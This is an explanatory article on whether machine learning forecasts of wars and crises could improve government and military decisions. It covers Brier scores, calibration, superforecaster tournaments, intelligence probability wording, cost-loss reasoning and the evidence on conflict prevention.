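# Machine learning forecasts in high-stakes government and military decisions

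## What a forecast is and how its accuracy is measured

A machine learning forecast of a world event is a probability, produced by a computer model, that the event, such as the start of a war or the fall of a government, will happen within a stated period. One proposal in defense and AI policy is that political leaders and command staffs should consult these forecasts when they make grave decisions, such as whether to mobilize or how to respond to an ambiguous move by an adversary. Leaders already depend on a kind of forecast, because anyone who chooses a foreign policy is predicting that its benefits will outweigh its drawbacks, as Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) point out in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. But people seldom write that prediction down in a form that anyone could later check against events.

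### Forecasts, warnings, scenarios and recommendations

A probabilistic forecast is a stated probability that a precisely defined event will happen by a given date. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) gives an example from a US government tournament: "Will Serbia be officially granted EU candidacy by 31 December 2011?" A forecaster answers with a probability, such as 35%, and after that date anyone can check what happened. A statement like "tension in the Balkans will remain high" can't be checked this way, because no particular event would count against it.

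Forecasting differs from detecting something already under way. Sherman Kent's essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), which draws on his years on the board that approved US national intelligence estimates, describes an officer briefing colleagues on aerial photographs. The officer first reports a new airfield, which the camera recorded. He then says it is almost certainly military, which is an inference about a present fact. Finally, he says the country will probably lengthen the runways, which its government may not yet have decided to do. Only this last statement is a forecast. An alert that a missile has left its silo is detection, because the launch has either happened or not. Better sensors can settle doubts about such an alert but not about whether a government will order a launch next month, so a good record at detection is poor evidence of skill at forecasting.

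A warning draws leaders' attention to a danger so that they prepare for it, and it doesn't have to include a probability. Kent wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", with no qualifier, for important dangers whose odds they could not estimate, hoping to prompt contingency plans. A forecast of 5% may justify a warning if the potential loss is large enough. Policymakers can still ignore a warning after analysts have done their job, and *Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015) describes how this happened with a 1990 US estimate on Yugoslavia.

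A scenario describes one way events might unfold, and planners use it to think through consequences. It usually has no probability attached. Adding details can make a scenario more vivid, but it also makes it less probable, because all the details would have to come true. Scenarios and forecasts serve different purposes, and *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes using forecasting alongside scenario planning, not as a replacement for it.

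A recommendation to act requires a judgment of how good or bad the possible outcomes are, which no forecast contains. Whether a 20% chance of attack justifies mobilizing depends on the burdens of mobilizing and the harm of being caught unprepared. US intelligence agencies try to keep forecasts separate from recommendations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which applies to all of them, prohibits analysts from shaping an assessment to advocate a policy.

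### Two ways of forecasting, and two kinds of machine

Researchers divide forecasting into statistical and judgmental, as *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) explains. In statistical forecasting, people fit a model to structured records of the past and use its forecasts without adjusting them individually. This works well when there are many past observations and conditions have not changed much. In judgmental forecasting, people weigh news, history and reasoning case by case, which suits questions where records are thin or conditions have shifted. They may consult a statistical model, but they treat its output as one piece of evidence.

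Statistical models that forecast conflict learn from tables in which each row might stand for one country in one month. Each column holds a variable, a measured input such as last month's battle deaths or the price of bread. The model learns from past rows which combinations of values tended to come before fighting, then uses each country's newest row to estimate the probability of fighting there.

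Language models make judgmental forecasts. Such a system takes a question in ordinary English, searches for relevant news, reasons about it in text and gives a probability. Zou and colleagues built early versions, one of which retrieved the most relevant news article for each day that a question stayed open and revised its forecast as the articles accumulated. Their best model answered 65% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human crowd's last forecast before each question closed. Those models were very small by later standards, and language models have since improved greatly.

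Researchers test machine forecasters on events that are already over, because waiting for outcomes could take years. A person who knows how the Soviet Union ended cannot honestly forecast its collapse from the viewpoint of 1980, but a machine can if it has been given no later information. If it has, the test suffers from leakage, which means the model has information that would not have been available when the forecast was due. For example, a language model trained on text from 2022 may reproduce the answer to a question about 2021 from its training data. Zou and colleagues guarded against this by sorting more than 200 gigabytes of news by date and giving the model only what had appeared by the day of the forecast. Leakage can also affect statistical models, for instance when their tables contain casualty figures corrected years later.

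### The Brier score

One forecast can almost never be proved wrong. If a forecaster gives an event 80% and it does not happen, that may be the one time in five. Accuracy therefore has to be an average over many questions, and the usual measure is the Brier score. For each question it takes the forecast probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares the gap:

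score = (f − o)²

A forecast of 80% has a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier Scores*).

When a forecast is scored by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 80% and reports 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Overstating confidence by reporting 100% raises the expected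 score to 0.20, because the one miss in five adds a full point. Being too cautious and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25.

Published scores use two scales. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950) added up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, including the event not happening. For yes-or-no questions this doubles the score, so the worst possible score is 2 and always forecasting 50% earns 0.5. Specialists sometimes mix the two scales up. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) write out the doubled formula for a 60% forecast that came true, but print 0.16, the answer on the smaller scale. Scores below use the 0-to-1 scale unless stated otherwise.

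### Calibration and the base rate

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Checking this means grouping forecasts by probability and counting how often the events in each group happened. Brier did this for 85 forecasts of rain and found marked overconfidence. When the forecaster gave rain a probability of 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

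Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can be well calibrated and still tell a leader nothing useful. If civil war breaks out in one country in a hundred each year, the base rate, meaning how often an event of the same kind has happened in comparable cases, is 1%. A forecaster who gives 1% for every country, every year, is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes a country on the brink of civil war from a stable one. This forecaster's Brier score is also very good, at 0.0099. Even a forecaster who says civil war can't happen anywhere would score 0.0100, because errors about such rare events barely change an average over so many quiet years.

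A fair comparison scores forecasters on the same questions and compares each of them with the base rate. The Brier skill score measures improvement over a reference forecast, such as the base rate, by dividing the forecaster's score by the reference forecast's score and subtracting the result from 1. Zero means no improvement over the reference, and 1 means perfect accuracy. In Brier's own example, it rained on three of the ten days forecast. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 because they distinguished wet days from dry ones, which gives a skill score of about 0.55.

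A forecaster should still start with the base rate, and one with no other knowledge should give it as the forecast. But in world politics it is hard to decide which cases are comparable. A war with North Korea could be grouped with the very few wars between nuclear-armed states or with the many crises on the Korean peninsula, and the two groups would give quite different base rates.

### The tournaments and the superforecasters

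Until 2011 there was little systematic evidence on how well anyone forecasts geopolitical events. In earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts had often struggled to beat simple statistical rules. After a report from the US National Academy of Sciences urged intelligence agencies to track their accuracy, the agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), set up a competition called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which ran for four years. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes how five university-based teams recruited forecasters, asked them the same kinds of geopolitical questions and competed to produce the most accurate probabilities, as measured by Brier scores.

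The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, won the forecasting tournament every year. Its volunteers were mostly educated amateurs. In the first two years, 743 of them made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events, and their skill was surprisingly consistent over time. The project randomly assigned volunteers to training and to teams, and both improved accuracy. Trainees learned to start with comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking. Frequent updating was the strongest behavioral predictor of accuracy.

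At the end of each year the project put the most accurate 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, in elite teams. Their scores did not fall back toward the average the following year, as they should have if their success had been mostly luck. Mellers and colleagues report mean scores of 0.189 for untrained individuals, 0.136 for trained teams and 0.093 for superforecasters, apparently on the scale from 0 to 1. For someone who is always equally confident and perfectly calibrated, a score of 0.189 corresponds to being 75% sure and right 75% of the time, and 0.093 to about 90%. The gap may partly reflect which questions people chose to attempt, so researchers often compare forecasters on the same question.

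Pooling the forecasts improved accuracy further. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the average closer to 0 or 1. It makes sense to do this because each forecaster is cautious for lack of information that others may have. In the version Martin uses, an average of 80% becomes 89%. A claim that a machine matches superforecasters is therefore stronger if the comparison is with their pooled forecast, which is usually harder to beat than a typical member of the group.

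Superforecasters owe part of their reputation to a stronger claim, unsupported by the evidence, that they beat professional analysts with access to secrets by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reexamined the underlying study and found that the winning forecasts came from a weighted pool of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. The losing forecasts came from a prediction market in which intelligence staff traded on the outcomes of events and the price served as the probability. When the Good Judgment Project's volunteers also used a market, the two sides did about equally well, so much of the advantage probably came from the method of pooling. Superforecasters remain a demanding human standard, since few other people have comparable records of scored forecasts on world politics. It is unknown whether they outdo a well-informed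 analyst working on the analyst's own country.

### How leaders usually receive probabilities

Intelligence estimates usually express probability in words. In March 1951, a US estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility." A State Department official asked Kent what odds this meant and was startled to hear about 65 to 35 in favor, because he had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

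Ten years later, the same problem may have contributed to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In the account that Mellers and colleagues retell, the US joint chiefs of staff put the chances of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy in a report that the plan had "a fair chance." The report's author meant "not too good," but Kennedy reportedly took it more favorably.

Kent proposed tying a few phrases to ranges of odds, and met resistance from colleagues whom he nicknamed the poets. ODNI now requires something close to his scheme:

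| Phrase | Alternative phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. An analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely, but is not allowed to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The scale has no phrase for likelihoods below 1%, so an analyst has no standard way to tell a president that a risk is one in a thousand rather than one in a hundred.

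Rounding forecasts to these steps loses information. Mellers and colleagues report that when researchers rounded tournament forecasts to the seven categories, the mean Brier score worsened by only 0.5% for untrained individuals but by 6.1% for superforecasters. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, in The Cipher Brief, is a former analyst's case for using four steps instead, because analysts rarely use the official seven and mostly write "likely" or "unlikely." That may well be how analysts work, but the rounding results are evidence against the further claim that a coarser scale would be more accurate.

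Vague wording also makes it hard to measure the accuracy of ordinary intelligence reports. When two researchers compared such reports with the intelligence agencies' own prediction market, they had to ask five outside analysts to infer probabilities from the text. The researchers concluded that the market was more accurate, but Mandel (2019) disputed this in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*.

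The market ran on a classified network from 2010 until its funding expired in 2020, and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Yet finished intelligence reports cited it only about once or twice a year. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the government's forecasting programs and asked what would help such efforts last. In their answers, 60% cited bureaucratic politics, 56% a lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and 48% ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned the difficulty of seeing how the forecasters had reached their numbers. The researchers already knew most of this small group through forecasting projects or academic work, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. Britain has since set up its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, and the research organization RAND runs one to advise the US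 government.

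## The argument for giving leaders machine forecasts

One version of the proposal comes from researchers who worry about the dangers of AI itself. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) included improving the judgment of political leaders and military command centers in a list of technical problems for machine learning researchers. They reasoned that even a reliable technology is dangerous if the institutions in charge of it decide badly. Nuclear weapons were reliable during the Cold War, yet misunderstanding and political turmoil led to several close calls. The researchers called the approach speculative and rated it two out of three each for importance, neglectedness and tractability.

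### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. Leaders make their most pivotal decisions during crises, and future crises may be as dangerous as those of the Cold War.
2. Many of these decisions rest on forecasts, most of which people make.
3. Machine learning systems could forecast more accurately than people, because they could combine more information, work faster, be nonpartisan and consider several perspectives.
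4. Leaders with more accurate forecasts would make fewer rash decisions and would be less likely to escalate a conflict inadvertently.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that researchers should build forecasting systems for leaders, though they warn that leaders might rely on them too heavily or take more risks because of them. They also want an advisory system that would raise overlooked questions, find similar past cases and suggest options. They hope the two tools together would lead to fewer rash decisions, so forecasting alone might achieve less.

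In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) want machine forecasts to help leaders in situations where they can't see far ahead, passions run high, and there is so little time that people may act on gut reactions. People are liable to make egregious errors under these conditions, and Hendrycks and Mazeika think that this is how the world has come closest to a global catastrophe, including in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. They expect better judgment among leaders to make conflict less likely, which would weaken the pressure to turn AI into weapons. Better judgment might also protect leaders from highly persuasive AI systems.

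### What leaders need to know in a crisis

The Cuban Missile Crisis is good evidence that a few people can come close to catastrophe within days, but weaker evidence that they were thinking badly. *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (Suedfeld and Tetlock, 1977) scored government leaders' messages for integrative complexity. Simple, rigid responses that use little information score low, while flexible ones that draw fine distinctions and use a lot of information score high. Messages were less complex in crises that ended in war. Complexity fell as the 1914 crisis approached its climax, but rose in 1962. Messages may not reflect what leaders think in private, but by this measure the Cuban crisis is a poor example of leaders falling back on gut reactions.

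The forecasts that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, which cover the next few months or years, also don't match the needs of a president who has to decide this week. That president mostly needs to know how the adversary would respond to each option. In 1962, for example, it mattered whether Soviet ships would turn back at a blockade and whether Soviet forces would retaliate after an air strike. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that future models could provide such conditional forecasts, such as a 60% chance of an event if some other event happens and 25% if it does not. But a president takes only one option, so nobody learns how good the forecasts about the others were. A good record on ordinary questions would be only indirect evidence of skill at conditional ones.

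### The claim that machines could be more accurate

Some of the claimed advantages of machines are easy to accept. Computers read faster than people. Zou and colleagues add that skilled human forecasters are scarce, so people produce careful forecasts on only a few questions. A machine could cover far more, which would be useful even if it were no more accurate than a good analyst. Zou and colleagues also expect machines to find patterns in data with too many variables for people to follow, but whether this improves forecasts of war is still an open question.

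The claim that machines would be nonpartisan rests partly on incentives. At a June 2026 panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Philip Tetlock said that prominent experts have little reason to state numerical forecasts, because at best they tie with less prominent rivals, and they lose status if they are wrong. A machine has no status to lose, but the news and official records it learns from may be slanted, and an agency that commissions a model could favor one whose forecasts suit its policies. Hendrycks and colleagues offer no evidence that machine forecasts are less partisan in practice.

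The only study cited for the claim about accuracy is about human leaders. *Integrative Complexity Theory and Forecasting International Crises* (Raphael, 1982) tested whether the integrative complexity of US and Soviet foreign policy elites fell before the Berlin crises of June 1948 and June 1961. Between 1946 and 1962 it fell significantly in only two periods, each ending six months before one of the crises. Someone tracking the measure would therefore have had about half a year's notice of both crises and no false alarms. Complexity rose again once each crisis had begun, and both ended peacefully.

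These results come from two crises in one relationship, and Raphael already knew when both had happened. The study is probably relevant because complex thinking includes considering several perspectives, and danger seemed to grow when leaders did less of this thinking. If so, it is a reason to help leaders consider more perspectives. But Raphael did not compare machine forecasts with human ones, so the study provides little evidence about whether a machine would forecast better than leaders do.

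In a later study of the same measure, the 2024 dissertation *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, Morrison used software to score texts by American, British and Russian or Soviet heads of government from the 19th century to the 21st. Lower complexity was associated with greater reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths. But it had no statistically significant relationship with starting the violence, which is what a forecaster of war most needs to anticipate.

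Hendrycks and colleagues suggest testing machine forecasters on pivotal historical events, using only data from before each event. The test would also need to include tense periods that did not end in disaster, because a model that always forecast disaster would do very well on a test made up only of disasters. In 2021 no such test existed, and the claim that machines could forecast crises better than human forecasters was a conjecture.

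### When a more accurate forecast is worth having

Suppose that machines do forecast more accurately. A leader benefits only if the forecasts lead to different decisions, and the cost-loss rule, a simple result from decision theory, shows when they should. Let a protective action cost C and avert a loss of L. A leader who acts pays C for certain, while one who does nothing can expect to lose p × L, where p is the probability of the event. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the leader should act whenever

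p > C / L

For example, if acting causes a loss of 10 and prevents a loss of 100, the leader should act when the probability of attack is above 10%. If the leader knows only that the base rate of attack is 5%, the best policy is never to act, which loses an average of 5 per case, compared with 10 for acting every time.

Now suppose that a calibrated model gives a probability of 32% to a tenth of the cases and 2% to the rest. In 1,000 cases, the leader acts on the 100 with high probabilities and spends 1,000. Of those 100 cases, 32 would have ended in attack. The other 900 include 18 attacks, which cost 1,800. The total is 2,800, or 2.8 per case. The model has therefore cut the average cost by 44%, even though most of its alarms were false and more than a third of the attacks came without an alarm.

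Another model gives half of the cases 3% and the other half 7%. It is also calibrated, and its expected Brier score of 0.0471 is slightly better than the 0.0475 from always forecasting the base rate. But neither probability reaches 10%, so the leader still never acts and gains nothing from the model.

| Forecasts available | What the leader does | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every case | Never acts | 5 |
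| 3% for half, 7% for half | Never acts | 5 |
| 32% for a tenth, 2% for the rest | Acts on the tenth | 2.8 |
| Perfect foresight | Acts only when an attack is coming | 0.5 |

A model that is useless for one decision can be useful for another. If action cost only 6, the leader would act when the forecast was 7%, and the previously worthless model would reduce the average cost from 5 to 4.5. If action cost 40, even a forecast of 32% would not justify it. Sending an envoy costs much less than mobilizing an army, so a government might have good reason to use a model to decide whether to send an envoy but no reason to use it to decide whether to mobilize. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute made a related argument at the Harvard panel, that researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about and then ask how forecasting can help answer them.

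The rule assumes that action averts the whole loss. If it averted only 30% of the loss, the leader would need a probability above 33% to justify acting, and the better model would become worthless too. Timing also matters, because late action may avert less of the loss. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which revisits Pearl Harbor, an alert that comes too late for people to respond counts as a miss.

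More accurate forecasts could prevent some rash decisions. A leader who thinks the chance of attack is 30% when it is 3% may mobilize needlessly and alarm the other side. A better forecast would correct that mistake. But better forecasts can prevent only escalation based on a false belief, because a leader who correctly learns that war is likely may decide to strike first.

### What early action could save

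The losses from war are very large. Output falls by about 7% over five years, on average, in countries where fighting takes place, according to 2026 research by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) described in The Standard's *Wars impose deep and prolonged economic costs on countries, IMF research finds*. The damage lasts more than a decade. The World Bank's *As Conflicts Surge Around the World, New Approaches to Prevention* (2018) describes a joint study by the United Nations and the World Bank, which estimated that preventing violent conflict could save up to $70 billion a year on average.

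The highest recent estimates use machine forecasts directly. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), an IMF working paper, combines a model of how countries move between stages of conflict risk with a machine learning system that draws on nearly 6 million news articles. In a simplified version with four stages, a country at very low risk has a 97% chance of still being at that level three months later. A country in the most violent stage has to pass through high-risk stages, where it may relapse, before it can return to safety. Economists call this the conflict trap, and because of it, preventing one war may also prevent several later ones.

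A simulated policymaker then decides repeatedly whether to pay for an intervention that improves a country's chances of moving toward peace. Early interventions are much cheaper than late ones. In a country with Pakistan's population, building institutions at an early stage of risk would cost $164 million a quarter, while peacekeeping and similar measures in the most violent stage would cost $9.45 billion, under the highest of three cost assumptions. The damage from conflict includes lost output, aid, displaced people and deaths, with each life valued at $900,000.

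Each dollar spent on prevention returned between $26 and $75 in countries without recent violence, as much as $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence, and $27 in countries already suffering high violence. The return was $16 in an earlier World Bank calculation, which did not include the conflict trap in this way. Mueller and colleagues stress that these gains require governments to accept false alarms, as the leader in the cost-loss example must. They also found that 77% of high-risk countries with recent violence were missing from the official list of fragile states that the World Bank and IMF use, so forecasts could direct attention to places that institutions overlook.

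These returns depend heavily on Mueller and colleagues' assumptions that a policy is 10% effective at shifting a country's chances toward peace and that governments can start it within a quarter. They consider 10% conservative, because related research suggests that interventions could reduce violence by nearly half. They also estimate that IMF programs reduce the likelihood of violence by 1.5 to 4 percentage points, though the IMF, which published their paper, is not the most neutral source on its own programs. But the simulated policy is abstract, and they say they are not trying to find the true value of any specific intervention.

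Martin, Abbasi and McAdams, who are developing ways to measure the cost-effectiveness of peacebuilding, think this is where the evidence is weakest. Many studies have found that programs reduce crime, violence or support for aggression on a small scale, but there is only weak evidence that they prevent large outbreaks of violence. Nobody knows, for instance, how many former fighters would have to receive psychological support to stop a war from resuming. The $103 return is therefore better read as an estimate of what prevention would be worth if it worked as assumed.

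The return on prevention is also different from the value of the forecast, because a government could spend the same money on prevention without a forecast. To value the forecast, researchers have to compare a policymaker who has it with one who does not. *'If You Only Have a Hammer'* (Rauh, Seimon and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for a policymaker who can act early to prevent conflict or late to de-escalate it. In its simulation, using a forecast was worth more than 60% of a country's GDP. The figure is so large because repeated wars cause large losses, and it assumes that the policymaker has an intervention that works and always uses it when the forecast warrants it.

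At least one government has wanted this kind of analysis. In *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model*, Mueller, Rauh and Ruggieri describe an earlier version of their model that they developed for the UK Foreign Office, intended as a benchmark for internal debates about which countries deserve priority and when the critical periods are.

### Warnings that leaders do not act on

Leaders often do nothing after a warning, even an accurate one. In October 1990 a US National Intelligence Estimate, which Treverton and Miles studied, forecast that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federation within a year and would probably break up within two. The analysts expected bitter and lasting ethnic violence but thought a full-scale war between the republics was unlikely. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence the following June, fighting began within days, and by the spring of 1992 there was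 war in Bosnia. The analysts were right about the breakup, but their estimate had almost no effect on US policy.

Greater accuracy would probably not have helped. The US government was preoccupied with Iraq's occupation of Kuwait and upheaval in the Soviet Union, and the analysts had concluded that the United States and its allies could do little to hold Yugoslavia together. Under the cost-loss rule, an action that prevents no harm is not worth taking, however likely the harm is. Leaders might have had more use for forecasts of how much bloodshed different policies, such as sending peacekeepers early, would prevent, but those are conditional forecasts of the kind that is hardest to check.

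One case can't show how often this happens. Failures are also easier to find than successes, because when leaders heed a warning and prevent a war, historians have no war to explain. Still, the Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* reports that efforts to anticipate and prevent conflict have repeatedly fallen short, with only a few successes.

The UN found that over two decades the world has spent about one dollar on peace-related aid for every hundred on its militaries, as Ryan (2026) reports in *Why Peacebuilding Stays Underfunded*. The Toda Peace Institute's *A Hundred Dollars for War, One for Peace* reports that peacebuilding's share of aid to the most fragile countries has dropped from 12% to 7% since 2020. It concludes that the large estimates of savings have not changed how governments budget. The UN attributes part of the underfunding to peacebuilding's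 weak data and evidence, an explanation Ryan considers important but incomplete.

In the earlier example, a leader who always acted on the better model's alarms saved 2.2 per case. Perfect foresight would save 4.5, but a leader who acted on only a quarter of perfect warnings would save about 1.1. A government that usually ignores warnings would therefore gain more by acting reliably on the imperfect model than by getting a perfect one and still ignoring most of its warnings.

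Few people who favor machine forecasts want to close the gap by handing the response over to machines. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, told the Harvard panel that she wanted predictive tools to take her up to the point of decision, with human judgment and responsibility before anyone carries the decision out. That is a sensible safeguard against bad forecasts, but it also lets leaders disregard good ones. Whether better forecasts lead to better decisions therefore depends on institutions as much as on technology.

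### Whether forecasting research could make AI more dangerous

Hendrycks and Mazeika, who support the proposal, raise another objection. A method that makes AI systems better at forecasting might also make them better at planning and much else, which could hasten the arrival of the powerful systems they fear. They therefore call this area of research tentative. Zou and colleagues, whose team included both men, discuss the same problem in an appendix. They quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that "prediction is the essence of intelligence" and describe the relationship between forecasting and general capabilities as unclear.

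Zou and colleagues see some reason to think that forecasting can be improved without advancing general AI capabilities. Among people, intelligence test scores predict forecasting skill only moderately, and barely at all at the extremes. People can also partly learn the skill, which suggests that forecasting near-term geopolitical events is a specific ability. Researchers could therefore engineer better forecasting systems, for instance by improving how those systems search the news, without changing the underlying models. If advancing general capabilities proves hard to avoid even with this approach, Zou and colleagues suggest that safety researchers stop working on forecasting.

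The comparison with people is weak evidence about machines, whose abilities may be related in different ways. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, systems that retrieved news forecast more accurately as the models grew larger, which suggests that forecasting draws on general ability. But the objection is that forecasting research speeds up general progress, and this result shows only that general progress improves forecasts. Any such speedup is probably small, since AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve their models whatever forecasting researchers do. Zou and colleagues don't specify how large a side effect would be too large, so it is hard to say when their condition for stopping would apply. In any case, the condition concerns research to build better forecasters, and a government that consults an existing model does not make it more capable.

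## Whether using more variables makes forecasts better

The hope that machines will find patterns in more data than people can follow combines three independent claims: that a long list of variables contains information about future wars that a short list would miss, that machines weigh the same information more consistently than people do, and that machines can process far more news and reports than any analyst. The evidence is strong for consistent weighting, mixed for processing more text and weak for more variables.

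### What people do with extra information

People struggle with long lists of variables. The psychologist Paul Slovic described a well-known demonstration of this to financial researchers in 1973, in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. His team recruited eight expert handicappers, who predict the results of horse races, and showed them 88 variables from the charts that bettors use. Each handicapper picked the 5 variables he would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40 he would want if he could have more.

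The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence retells the study as a lesson for intelligence analysts in *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999). The researchers disguised 40 past races so that nobody could recognize them, and the handicappers ranked the top five horses in each. They did this four times for every race, with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 variables, and stated their confidence each time.

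With 5 variables, the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time, according to *Additional information*, a chapter of an online guide to decision making. Guessing among ten horses would have given 10%. They expected to be right 19% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With 10 variables they were still right 17% of the time, but their confidence had risen to 24%. Average accuracy was no better with 20 variables. With 40 it was still 17%, but confidence had passed 30%.

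Three handicappers became less accurate with more variables, two improved, and three stayed about the same. In a passage of the talk quoted in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), Slovic reports that the handicappers often changed their rankings when they judged the same race again, and that they did so more often when they had more variables.

Eight people ranking 40 races produced only 320 rankings at each step, so chance alone could move the accuracy figure by about two percentage points and hide a modest gain. The handicappers had also chosen their favorite variables first, which left less useful ones for later. More importantly, we can't tell from the study whether the other 35 variables held any useful information. A machine might have used them to do better than the handicappers, but only if they did.

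Later experiments confirm the effect on confidence. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. More information can also reduce accuracy. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov asked people to predict basketball games from each team's win record and the halftime score, and told half of the participants which teams were playing. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident but made participants less accurate, because they paid less attention to the statistics.

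Experts also tend to overestimate how many variables they use. In one experiment that the Center for the Study of Intelligence describes, stock market analysts predicted the growth of 50 securities and then explained how they had weighed the evidence. Researchers used the predictions to calculate how much weight each analyst had actually given each variable. At least eight studies in various fields have used this method, and the calculated weights always described the experts' judgments better than the experts did. The experts thought they were balancing many factors but relied mostly on a few. An adviser who tells a president that he has considered forty factors has probably given much weight to only a handful.

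### Why simple formulas do well

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' informal predictions with predictions from statistical formulas, and the formulas usually did at least as well. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later retrospective on this research. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons of the two methods and found that the informal method was more accurate in at most about 5% of them. Nearly half were approximate ties, so the results are better evidence that formulas are rarely less accurate than that they are much more accurate.

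Doctors' diagnoses are a partial exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that formulas for diagnosing disease were rarely better than doctors' judgment. Usually one method missed fewer sick patients and the other wrongly diagnosed fewer healthy ones. Which method is better then depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The same is true when a leader uses a forecast to decide whether to mobilize.

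Mathematically simple formulas can match experts. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, discusses linear models, which multiply each variable by a weight and add up the results. Some use weights fitted to actual outcomes. Others imitate a particular judge, using weights fitted to that person's past predictions. Both kinds predicted better than human judges. Dawes argued that even linear models with random weights were better than real judges, as long as each variable counted in the right direction.

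It seems odd that a copy of a judge could outperform the judge, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that the rule a judge tries to follow has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Mood, fatigue and distraction add random variation to the judgments, and suppose this variation is as large as the variation that comes from the rule. The correlation between judgments and outcomes then falls to

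0.50 / √2 ≈ 0.35

A formula that applies the judge's rule without the random variation gets back to 0.50. The whole improvement comes from treating similar cases alike, since the formula uses no information that the judge lacked.

Dawes's result applies where people can code both the variables and the outcome as numbers. Analysts can do this for battle deaths or the price of bread, but coding a dictator's intentions or an ambassador's impression that a counterpart is bluffing is much harder. A formula that leaves out such evidence might be less accurate than a person who has it. Researchers could code an analyst's impressions and add them to the formula, but the forecast would still depend heavily on human judgment.

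Philip Tetlock reached conclusions similar to Meehl's about political forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. Experts were hardly more accurate about their own specialties than well-read outsiders. Crude rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did at least as well as most of the experts. These rules used much less information than the experts had, so the results support using statistical models but give no reason to think that the models need many variables.

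### How a model uses hundreds of variables

The traditional statistical model of civil war is logistic regression. It adds up weighted variables, as Dawes's models do, and converts the total into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a variable, and each b is the weight that best fits past cases. The model can include hundreds of variables, but in this basic form a one-unit increase in any variable changes the total by a fixed amount, whatever the values of the others.

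The effect of one variable on the risk of war may depend on another, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, a drought might increase the risk of fighting only where the government is too weak to deliver food. Other variables may have thresholds, so that rising bread prices might matter little until they pass a certain level. A researcher can add a few interactions and thresholds to a logistic regression by hand, but 100 variables have 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Nobody has theories about all of these, so machine learning could plausibly find patterns that people have missed.

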